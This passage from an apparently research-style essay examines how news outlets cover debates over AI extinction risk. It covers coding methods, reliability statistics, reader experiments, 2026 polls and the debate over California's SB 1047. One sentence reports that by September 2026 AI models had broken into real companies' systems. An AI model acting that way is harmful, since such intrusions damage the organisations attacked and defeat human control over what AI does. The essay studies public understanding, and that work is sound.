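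Allaham and colleagues built a broader list of search terms for their six-country study. They searched The New York Times for "A.I." and "Artificial Intelligence" and picked 31 relevant phrases from the most frequent ones in the results. They added nine more from 2,724 articles about AI failures and accidents. An editor who studies one outlet can use a shorter list and check it by reading everything the outlet published on two or three days to see which relevant articles the search missed.

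The choice of dates can distort the result in a similar way. Coverage from the week after 8 September 2026 would mostly feature Coxon and the people who replied to him, so a study of an outlet's habits should include some ordinary weeks.

Wire copy is a less obvious problem. Suppose one of the articles in the invented example was a wire report with two quotes in favour of slowing down, and 19 other newspapers printed it too. If the researcher adds those newspapers to the sample and counts every copy, there are 78 statements, 62 of them for slowing down, and the effective number falls from 3.2 to 2.1, even though no journalist has written anything new. Counting the report once is right for studying what journalists do, but counting every copy may be right for studying what readers see. A researcher can report both figures.

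Allaham and colleagues removed news aggregators and press-release sites, which reduced their links from 921,057 to 178,172. This kind of filter misses agency stories that newspapers publish on their own sites, so researchers also need to compare the texts to find these copies. Because of paywalls and dead links, Allaham and colleagues could then retrieve only 31,252 of the remaining articles, or 17.5%. Library databases often include newspapers that charge for access.

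### Choosing what to count

Counting statements shows how much space a position gets, while counting speakers shows how many people readers hear from. If an article quotes Altman five times and Hendrycks once, Altman has five-sixths of the statements but is one of two speakers.

Another option is to count paragraphs, which captures views that the reporter paraphrases at length. *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting* (2026), a study of American reports on deaths involving the police, sorts each paragraph by whether it gives officials' point of view, civilians' point of view, or only context. The researchers sorted the paragraphs of 100 articles by hand and used a computer model for 4,000 more.

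An outlet can also score very differently from its individual articles. *Measuring and explaining the diversity of voices and viewpoints in the news*, by Masini, Van Aelst and colleagues, covers 2,490 articles about immigration from 22 newspapers in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. About two-thirds of the articles that expressed a viewpoint expressed only one. Yet each newspaper divided its attention fairly evenly among the four viewpoints in the study, scoring 0.89 on average, where 1 means perfectly even. A daily reader would therefore have met most of the viewpoints, even though a single article would probably have shown only one.

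The effective number can separate these two kinds of variety, because the variety within the average article multiplied by the variety between articles equals the outlet's total. For example, suppose two outlets each publish two articles of the same length about a pause. One outlet quotes supporters and opponents equally in both articles, so it scores 2 within articles and 1 between them. The other quotes only supporters in one article and only opponents in the next, so it scores 1 within articles and 2 between them. Both outlets have a total of 2. To calculate the score within articles, the researcher first averages the articles' entropies, then raises e to the power of that average.

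Masini and colleagues also found that longer articles included more kinds of speakers, and that the longest, at over 600 words, included more viewpoints. A magazine will therefore tend to score higher on diversity than a wire agency, so a fair comparison uses articles of similar length. It also uses the same number of statements from each outlet, since a sample of three statements can't contain more than three positions.

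Recording who speaks isn't enough to measure how many positions coverage shows. Masini and Van Aelst (2017), in *Actor diversity and viewpoint diversity*, found that articles with a wider range of speakers also tended to contain a wider range of viewpoints. Masini (2019) examined whether articles that quote people also contain the arguments those people usually make, which he calls consonance. An article could quote Natalie Foster only on whether superintelligence is near and leave out her fear that workers will end up without social protection. Coders should therefore record only what Foster says in the article, even if they know she has other concerns.

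### Writing the codebook

The codebook is the set of written instructions that coders follow. For AI coverage, its questions can be the ones in dispute, such as how likely catastrophe is and what developers should do. Each question needs a short list of answers, a definition and an example for each answer, and rules for difficult cases, such as whether Amodei's call to "pace" development counts as slowing down. The answers should include "other" and also "doesn't say", because most quotes answer only one or two of the questions.

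A codebook with only two camps limits the result in advance. If the codebook for the invented outlet had only "for restrictions" and "against restrictions", the first three positions would merge into 36 statements and the last two into 4. The effective number would fall from 3.2 to 1.4, and it could never exceed 2 however varied the coverage was. A critic could not use this result as evidence that the press presents AI as a two-sided fight, because the codebook allowed only two sides.

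Many viewpoints are also neither for nor against anything. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints* (2025) gives the example of British news that treats immigration as a management problem. Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence is similar, because it isn't an argument for or against developers slowing down.

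### Testing agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

If two people apply the same codebook to the same statements and get different results, the effective number of positions depends on who did the coding. To check for this, both should code a sample without seeing each other's answers. Masini and colleagues tested agreement on a tenth of their articles.

The percentage of matching answers is a poor test, because people also match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

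α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the coders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two people give yes-or-no answers about ten items. Suppose the question is whether each statement asks for a slowdown. The coders disagree on four of the ten, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Together they gave 20 answers, 14 no and 6 yes. The chance that two answers picked at random from the 20 will differ is (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, which is about 0.10.

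The coders agreed 60% of the time, barely better than chance. In another of Krippendorff's examples, two people sort 12 items into five categories and agree on nine. Alpha is 0.69, because they are much less likely to agree by chance when there are five categories.

Researchers usually treat an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable, one from 0.67 to 0.79 as enough for tentative conclusions, and anything lower as unreliable. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses these cut-offs. Alphas for viewpoints are often too low to count as reliable. Masini and colleagues got alphas of 0.60 to 0.66 for viewpoints, although their coders gave the same answer about 92% of the time. Alpha drops sharply when a category is rare, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will often agree by chance. This could easily happen with a position that few people in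 AI coverage express, so researchers should publish both alpha and the percentage of agreement.

A low alpha often means that the instructions are unclear. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students judged whether texts dealt with an adversary's domestic politics, with an alpha of only about 0.27. After they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha rose to 0.64. Coders who disagree should discuss the cases, change the rules and test themselves again on new statements, because settling their differences on the old ones doesn't show whether they would agree on the rest of the sample.

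### Using a language model for the rest

Two people can code a few hundred statements by hand. For thousands, researchers increasingly give the codebook to a language model and compare its answers with the hand-coded sample. The studies disagree about how well this works, partly because they compare the models with different people. All the figures in the table are alphas:

| Study | Task | Between people | Between people and models |
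|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Seven political science tasks on which people agreed more | 0.61 on average | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Seven tasks on which people agreed less | 0.28 on average | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| *What Does the Model See?* | Conflict in news videos | 0.84 | 0.76 at best |
| *What Does the Model See?* | "Other people's voice" in news videos | 0.95 | 0.71 at best |

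Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models, and the ranges leave out the oldest, which did worse. They conclude that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. But their three coders had no training or practice on the tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The two coders in *What Does the Model See?* (2026) were trained, and on six of the seven features of news videos they agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with human coders. On the seventh, whether a video called on viewers to interact outside the platform, the best model scored 0.87 and the two coders 0.82.

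Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, also found that human coders consistently outperformed generative models at identifying frames in 3,314 American articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Smaller, older kinds of language model sometimes outperformed the generative models too. The researchers worked out the frames while reading the coverage, and studying AI news is more like that than like answering ready-made yes-or-no questions. So a model can probably replace a casual coder, but not necessarily a careful one.

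A model's consistency is not evidence of its accuracy, because it can make the same mistake every time. *What Does the Model See?* ran 50 videos through six models a second time, and each model repeated at least 97% of its answers. Yet the six models agreed with each other on "other people's voice" at an alpha of only 0.37.

The best evidence on measuring the share of unnamed groups is *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked six models to find every sourced statement in 34 news stories and say who made it, with "unnamed group of people" and "anonymous source" as separate types. The best model found 76.6% of the 557 statements. The highest accuracy for type of source was 88.5%, counting only the statements a model had found. No model scored above 35% at finding the reporter's reason for including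 a source. These models are now old, and newer ones may miss fewer statements. But if a model misses a quarter of them, and misses "insiders say" more often than a direct quote, the share will be too low. The models found more when the prompt asked for one type of source at a time, starting with the hardest.

Errors also build up across steps. In the six-country study, GPT-4o scored 0.90 at sorting harms into categories but only 0.82 at the earlier step of finding the relevant articles, and sorting can't recover articles missed at that step.

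The choice of model can also change a study's conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimates the risk of a wrong conclusion at 5% for detecting humour, but over 65% for classifying ideology or frames with some models. Careful prompts and choosing tasks on which people agree did little to reduce this risk. A researcher should therefore choose the model, prompt and comparison before looking at the results, then check whether a different model gives the same answer.

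Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the texts on which the models differ, because people tend to disagree about those texts too. Some statements will remain doubtful even then. Suppose a study has 200 statements, of which 40 clearly come from unnamed groups and 20 might, such as those from "Anthropic's safety team". The researcher can then report that between 20% and 30% of the statements come from unnamed groups.

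### What the two measures miss

Neither measure reflects prominence. An outlet could put all 24 statements for slowing down in its opening paragraphs and all the others near the end, and its effective number would still be 3.2. Coders can record which paragraph each statement appears in and recalculate the number for the first three paragraphs. Headlines need a separate count because many people read only the headline, which often merges positions that the article keeps separate.

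An article can also quote five positions accurately and then sum them up as "fears about AI". The effective number would be high, although the reporter has merged the positions in the sentence readers are most likely to remember. Coders can catch this by marking every sentence that attributes one claim to several people and checking whether those people's quotes support it.

An outlet can raise its score through false balance, for example by quoting the few researchers who think AGI is impossible as often as the many who think it is here or nearly here. A low score isn't always a fault, since an article explaining Hendrycks's proposal may reasonably spend most of its space on Hendrycks. For a vote in Congress, an editor could compare the quotes with the number of legislators on each side. There is no comparable standard for extinction risk, so the editor has to judge how much space each argument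 deserves.

### Publishing the result

Other people can check a study only if they know how the researcher chose and coded the statements. A short notice for the invented outlet might read:

The study covers 30 articles published between 8 September and 31 October 2026, counting each wire report once. The articles contain 50 attributed statements on what AI developers should do. Two people each coded all 50, and 83% of their answers matched (alpha 0.74). Groups with no named member made 10 of the statements (20%). Named people made the other 40, which covered five positions. The effective number of positions was 3.2 in those 40 statements and 1.3 in the headlines. The codebook and the list of articles are available on request.

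## What readers take from the coverage

Content analysis measures what outlets publish, not what readers conclude from it. An outlet could present separate positions as one every day without changing anyone's mind, because readers may skim its articles or already hold firm opinions.

Coverage could change what people fear, what they think experts believe, and whom they trust, and it could change one of these without the others. One reader might finish an article no more afraid of extinction but newly convinced that experts agree about it. Another might trust scientists less after seeing two of them contradict each other. Researchers have studied fear of AI directly, but most of the evidence on perceived expert opinion comes from other topics, and there is hardly any evidence on trust.

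### Extinction warnings and concern about present harms

Opinion writers often claim that talk of extinction distracts people from real problems. Lennard did so in September 2026, but the argument was already familiar. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line to dispute it, and also cites a Washington Post article in which critics accused people worried about extinction of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

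Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to individual readers. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

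Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each. In May they rated how likely each was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The June participants answered all three questions.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed:

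| Rating of immediate harms | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, just short of significance after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |

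The researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance, because with that many tests a few would look significant by chance.

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the claim about distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely among American readers, but a small one remains possible. Britons took part only in May, so the June experiment can't show whether they react differently.

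Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing them. In a press release about the study, AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments have three main limits. First, participants read five headlines once, whereas someone who follows the news may read hundreds over several months. Second, they rated dangers without having to choose between them, so a person could give both kinds nine out of ten. Distraction is about limited attention, such as which article people open or what they ask their representative to do. Some of the experiments also collected rankings and petition signatures, but the researchers judged the distraction claim on the ratings. Third, people were already worried about bias, misinformation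 and job losses, so the result is weaker evidence about a harm that most readers have never heard of, which extinction headlines might keep out of the news altogether.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts governments or funders, rather than readers, from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, and the hype would then have to draw effort away from present harms. According to the paper, the first step is doubtful because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings, but executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms.

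*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the Zurich result as evidence only about individuals. It leaves open whether existential warnings affect funding, the choice of experts or regulators' attention. The evidence is therefore against a columnist's claim that the public has stopped caring about biased software, but a survey of readers can't settle whether ministers have stopped caring.

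### Benefits and dangers in the same article

An older experiment varied a whole article instead of headlines. For *From Skynet to Siri*, her master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) edited a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions. One version described the software's benefits, for example in health care. Another described its dangers, such as employers who want to know when their staff are bored. A third described both, and the fourth described neither. Each of 176 students read one version and then answered questions about AI.

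The versions made almost no difference to the students' worry, fear or opinions, and didn't affect trust. On average, students neither agreed nor disagreed that the AI industry's leaders would minimise the risks.

The one exception was that students who read about benefits and dangers together felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that the article seemed more credible because it acknowledged fears they already had. That is plausible, but she ran about 36 tests, and one or two would normally come out significant by chance.

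The students' existing fears were more striking than the effect of the article. In March 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Obozintsev asked them what they thought of when they heard about AI. Most described a threat to humanity, whichever version they were given, with answers such as "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet", the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. One article about a fairly mild technology is unlikely to change ideas people have picked up from years of films. Obozintsev also did not check that the students had read the article, but the short texts that Field gave AI researchers made no clear difference to their opinions either.

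### How two quotes change what experts seem to think

Most people learn what experts think from the few whom reporters quote. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested what happens when two quoted experts disagree.

In one experiment, 393 Americans each saw one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had voted on, along with the percentages who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% thought that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The panel was divided on the other two. For instance, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

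Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. When the panel largely agreed, people who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists than people who did not, even though everyone had the exact percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. When the panel was divided, the comments made little difference.

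Koehler also asked people to estimate films' review scores from tables showing how many critics had liked each one. Some participants saw only the tables, some also read the most positive and most negative reviews, and others also read two typical reviews. When he then asked how far the critics had agreed, the average rating of agreement was 2.5 among people who had read the clashing reviews, 3.6 among those who had seen only the tables, and 4.5 among those who had read typical reviews.

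The 4.5 figure is the closest thing to evidence on whether readers merge separate positions. All three groups saw the same films and tables, but adding two similar reviews made the critics seem more united than the tables alone did. An article that quotes two frightened researchers could make AI researchers seem more united in the same way. But people may judge films less carefully than threats to their lives, and Koehler's participants earned only 25 cents for about five minutes' work.

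Imundo (2021) reports three experiments on climate change. Reading a view that contradicts the scientific consensus lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. It made no difference whether the person contradicting the consensus was an expert. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) says that such reporting can damage people's ability "to distinguish fact from fiction", but the experiments measured only perceptions of the consensus and personal belief in climate change.

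The damage disappeared when participants then read a statement about where the weight of evidence lay, and some estimates even rose. Koehler's percentages were less effective. The table's position doesn't explain this, because estimates of agreement did not differ between people who saw it before the comments and people who saw it after. He suggests that individual comments are more vivid than figures. If he is right, a plain sentence such as "nearly all climate scientists disagree with him" may work better than a chart.

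### What carries over from climate to AI

Because researchers have counted climate scientists' views, they can tell that the public underestimates how much those scientists agree. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but the public's estimates range from 57% to 67%. A news report that gives each side equal space can widen that gap.

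Nobody has a comparable figure for extinction from AI, and experts don't even agree on which AI risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who each chose their three greatest concerns from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of experts, followed by centralised power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

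Field's respondents also disagreed about what other people get wrong. One thought the biggest risk was people ruling out catastrophe. Another thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI.

Extinction risk is therefore closer to the minimum wage question in Koehler's experiment, where two opposing comments made little difference to how united the panel seemed to participants. A reporter could still create false balance on another AI question, such as whether AGI is possible.

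Koehler's participants also had only two sides to consider. He suspects that two conflicting comments lead people to divide experts into two roughly equal groups, though he didn't test this. If he is right, two conflicting quotes about extinction would show readers that experts disagree but leave out experts whose main worry is something else.

The usual remedies for false balance are harder to apply to AI. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested two of them in discussions about vaccination. One was to invite more supporters than deniers of the scientific consensus, and the other was to warn the audience about false balance beforehand. Both require the editor to know which side has the evidence. A reporter covering the risk of extinction from AI can honestly write that researchers disagree and that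 no survey represents them all, but not that 97% of them are on one side.

### Do extinction warnings make people act?

Fear does not always lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They work for an advocacy foundation, a communications agency and a think tank. They think the risk of extinction is real, so they have no obvious reason to want these warnings to fail.

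An October 2025 study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people take action, such as signing a petition. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and the least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

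This is good evidence about which of the 18 messages people preferred, but it doesn't show that extinction messages have no effect. The method only ranks messages against each other, with no comparison group that saw none, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a badly written line about extinction could have done the same. According to the paper's summary, extinction was the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

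Trippenbach and colleagues also use Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which became a prominent example of harm linked to chatbots. But Google shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a huge peak for "AI suicide" makes the other lines look flat. Frightened people may also search for other terms. The researchers call the data illustrative.

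One proposed explanation for the public's lack of response is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. Its proponents admit they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did influence the public, and they explain this exception by saying that many viewers remembered the Second World War.

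If experience matters that much, events can change how people respond to a warning. By September 2026 AI models had broken into real companies' systems, and 69% of Americans told pollsters they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. This makes it harder to believe the paper's suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with warnings of extinction. Its narrower claim, that people are more likely to act on threats to jobs and children, could still be right, because following the news takes much less effort than contacting a representative.

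### Polls before and after September 2026

Many people were worried about AI well before Coxon resigned. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. In various polls, around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. But when people named important problems without prompting, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment.

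At least four American polls followed the September warnings. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports one for Politico, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports one by YouGov, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports one by Reuters/Ipsos. The latest is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | What people judged | Answers |
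|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Whether they worry about AI harming people by itself, or people using it to harm others | Most worry about the first, and more about the second |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September, 1,277 adults | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
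| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 17% can both be right, because someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction can reasonably be concerned about it. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 37% saw at least a significant one, and 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A reporter could use any of these three figures in a headline, and the surveys of AI researchers offer a similar choice.

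The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went beyond the poll, which asked about the size of the risk. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is accurate, but the summary below it says that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk". Only 26% chose that answer, and the rest of the two-thirds saw a bigger danger.

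Poll answers about what to do also depended on how the questions were worded. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing, while CBS News found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. A journalist could truthfully write that Americans want a pause or that they don't want to stop AI, and readers might not realise that the two are compatible.

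It is hard to tell how much people changed their minds in September. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The other polls have no published earlier results for the same questions. Quinnipiac's 73% is not directly comparable with the roughly 60% who feared losing control of AI in 2025, because the questions and countries were different.

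After weeks of headlines about extinction, respondents to both CBS News and Quinnipiac still worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. This fits the Zurich experiments, although misuse isn't limited to present harms and could include a future biological weapon.

Most of the questions about trust concerned the companies. In the June 2025 survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. In September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The Straits Times' headline called this harm "disaster". CBS News found that people tended not to expect the companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards. The distrust began before Coxon resigned, but the answers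 don't show whether his warning increased it. They also don't show whether people trust the scientists who warn about AI or the journalists who quote them.

No known poll asks people how much they think AI experts agree, so it is unclear whether the public overestimates that agreement. This is the mistake that coverage seems most likely to cause when it merges the experts' separate positions.

### An experiment on merged and separated positions

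No published experiment appears to have compared coverage that merges positions with coverage that separates them. Hoes and Gilardi compared different dangers, and Obozintsev compared benefits with dangers. Neither study varied whether readers could tell one person's view from another's.

Researchers could test this with an article about five people from the September story: Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Karpf and Lennard. A merged version would name all five and say that they warn of AI's dangers and want action. A separated version would give each person's claim and demand. A third version would divide them into two camps, and a control group would read an unrelated article. The merged version would need some neutral background to match the length of the separated one, so that researchers could tell whether readers were reacting to the positions or to the length.

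The questions could cover all three effects:

- **Fear:** participants rate several specific dangers, then divide 100 hours of a regulator's time among them. Unlike ratings, this forces them to choose, so it would reveal distraction.
- **Expert opinion:** participants say how many of the five want companies to stop training new models, and then estimate how many AI researchers in every 100 would agree. The first question has a correct answer even though the field has no consensus. The second shows whether people assume that the five speak for everyone.
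- **Trust:** participants rate the five people, the AI companies and the outlet.

The researchers should ask again two weeks later, because a difference that disappears by then matters less. They would need about 700 people in each of the four groups, or 2,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two groups (0.15 standard deviations). That is fewer people than in any of the three Zurich experiments. Spreading participants across several news stories would show whether the result depends on Coxon.

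Readers of the separated version would probably answer the question about the five people more accurately. They might also decide that nobody knows what is going on and trust all five less, since Koehler found that clashing reviews tended to make people less certain. Editors would then have to weigh accuracy against trust. If both versions produced the same answers, merging the positions would still misrepresent the people in the article, but there would be less reason to think it misleads the public.

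## What the coverage does to the policy debate

An article can affect a law without changing any voter's mind, for instance if a senator's staff read it or a president finds in it an opponent who is easy to dismiss. Coverage could influence policy in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | How it would work | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Lawmakers take up AI, or one danger from it, because the news is full of it | Bills, hearings and speeches that increase after coverage does, and not just after an event that explains both |
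| Supplying the terms | Officials adopt the press's words, such as "arms race" or "doomer" | Dated first uses that show the word moving from news to speeches, not the other way |
| Choosing the witnesses | Committees invite people whom reporters have made well known | Staff accounts of why they invited someone, or a comparison with equally qualified people whom reporters ignored |
| Offering an easy target | A politician answers the weakest claim in a merged group as if everyone had made it | The politician's words beside what the people in the group asked for |

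Anyone can check the last route with public documents. These can show that a politician merged positions, but not whether he learned to do so from the news.

### What researchers have measured

The largest count of AI frames in American news predates ChatGPT. In *Contending Frames*, a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then used lists of phrases to look for four frames. "Competition", which describes AI as a race between countries or companies, appeared 1,702 times. "World Without Work" appeared 688 times, "Economic Gold Rush" 670 and "Killer Robots" 480.

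Only 2.6% of the articles about AI contained any of the four. The researchers read 250 of the others and found six that the search should have caught. Six is a small number, but at that rate the search would have missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as it found.

The competition frame appeared most often in PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. PR Newswire used it 380 times, ahead of Forbes (230), CNN (119) and The New York Times (105). Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for 30% of the total. The frame also includes commercial rivalry, such as a "battle for talent", so the count doesn't measure how often journalists described an arms race with China.

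The search terms for the "Killer Robots" frame included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so it would cover both a campaigner for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a researcher who fears losing control of a superintelligence. The frame peaked in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active, which suggests that campaigners can affect coverage as well as be affected by it.

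Imbrie and colleagues warn that the competition frame could undermine international cooperation on AI safety, but they did not test this. Politicians also use the frame. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a congressional hearing in June at which both parties supported keeping the country's lead over China. But the press may have been repeating politicians rather than influencing them, since the competition articles mentioned Donald Trump more often than anyone else.

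*Setting the AI Agenda*, a Swedish study by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), examined who writes opinion articles about AI. It collected articles published in leading newspapers up to October 2023 and kept the 74 that focused on AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people in industry 15, politicians 14 and non-profit organisations 10, while people from industry and academia wrote the other four together. About two-fifths of the articles were mainly about short-term risks, and 11 were about long-term ones, including extinction. Risk was not a central argument in the rest.

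In the national debate, no politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it.

The researchers conclude that academics, not politicians, are leading the debate in Sweden. But writing the most articles is not the same as having the most influence, and much of the law that applies to AI in Sweden comes from the European Union. The figures should also be read with caution, because the breakdown of politicians' articles by risk adds up to 12, not 14, and the researchers divided the texts among three coders without reporting how closely the coders agreed.

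Neither study traces the effect of coverage on a bill, hearing or speech, and no published study appears to have done so for AI. Research on other subjects, reviewed by Bruinsma and colleagues, suggests that it would be difficult. In Britain, newspapers and politicians influence each other. In the United States, legislators respond to their own supporters, so coverage could influence them by changing what voters want. A study would have to separate these influences. American states would be a good place to try, since they have similar national news but different local news and bills.

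### California's SB 1047: two blocs and many reasons

A bill makes it easier to see what a merged debate leaves out, because everyone is arguing about the same text. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used. Their developers would have had to:

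- write a safety plan, publish a version of it and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm"
- be able to shut a model down completely
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours
- protect employees who reported dangers

Critical harm meant mass casualties, for example from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have applied to disasters far smaller than extinction, and it would not have paused or banned anything.

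Much of the coverage described a fight between the bill and the technology industry. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported an "uproar" in Silicon Valley. That August, a TechCrunch explainer's headline set a bill meant to prevent AI disasters against a Silicon Valley that feared it would cause one. But Anthropic, a San Francisco company, and Elon Musk both came down on the bill's side, and some opponents had little in common with the industry:

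| Person or body | Side | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | For | AI could cause a catastrophe, so developers need at least basic legal duties |
| Anthropic | For, with doubts | After amendments, the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Economic Security California Action | For, as a co-sponsor | Large companies should be accountable, and the public should have its own computing power |
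| OpenAI | Against | The federal government should make these rules |
| Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist | Against | The bill would hurt universities, small developers and open models |
| Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California | Against | It concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected present harms |

The bill's co-sponsors included the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of Natalie Foster's Economic Security Project, so two organisations with very different worries worked for the same bill. Lofgren opposed it because she thought it neglected discrimination and deepfakes, while OpenAI opposed it because it wanted the federal government to write the law.

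Coverage that merged these positions helped some of the bill's opponents. Yann LeCun said that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks. Some supporters were indeed motivated by existential risk, whether or not they were right about it, but his criticism didn't address those who supported the bill because they feared a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

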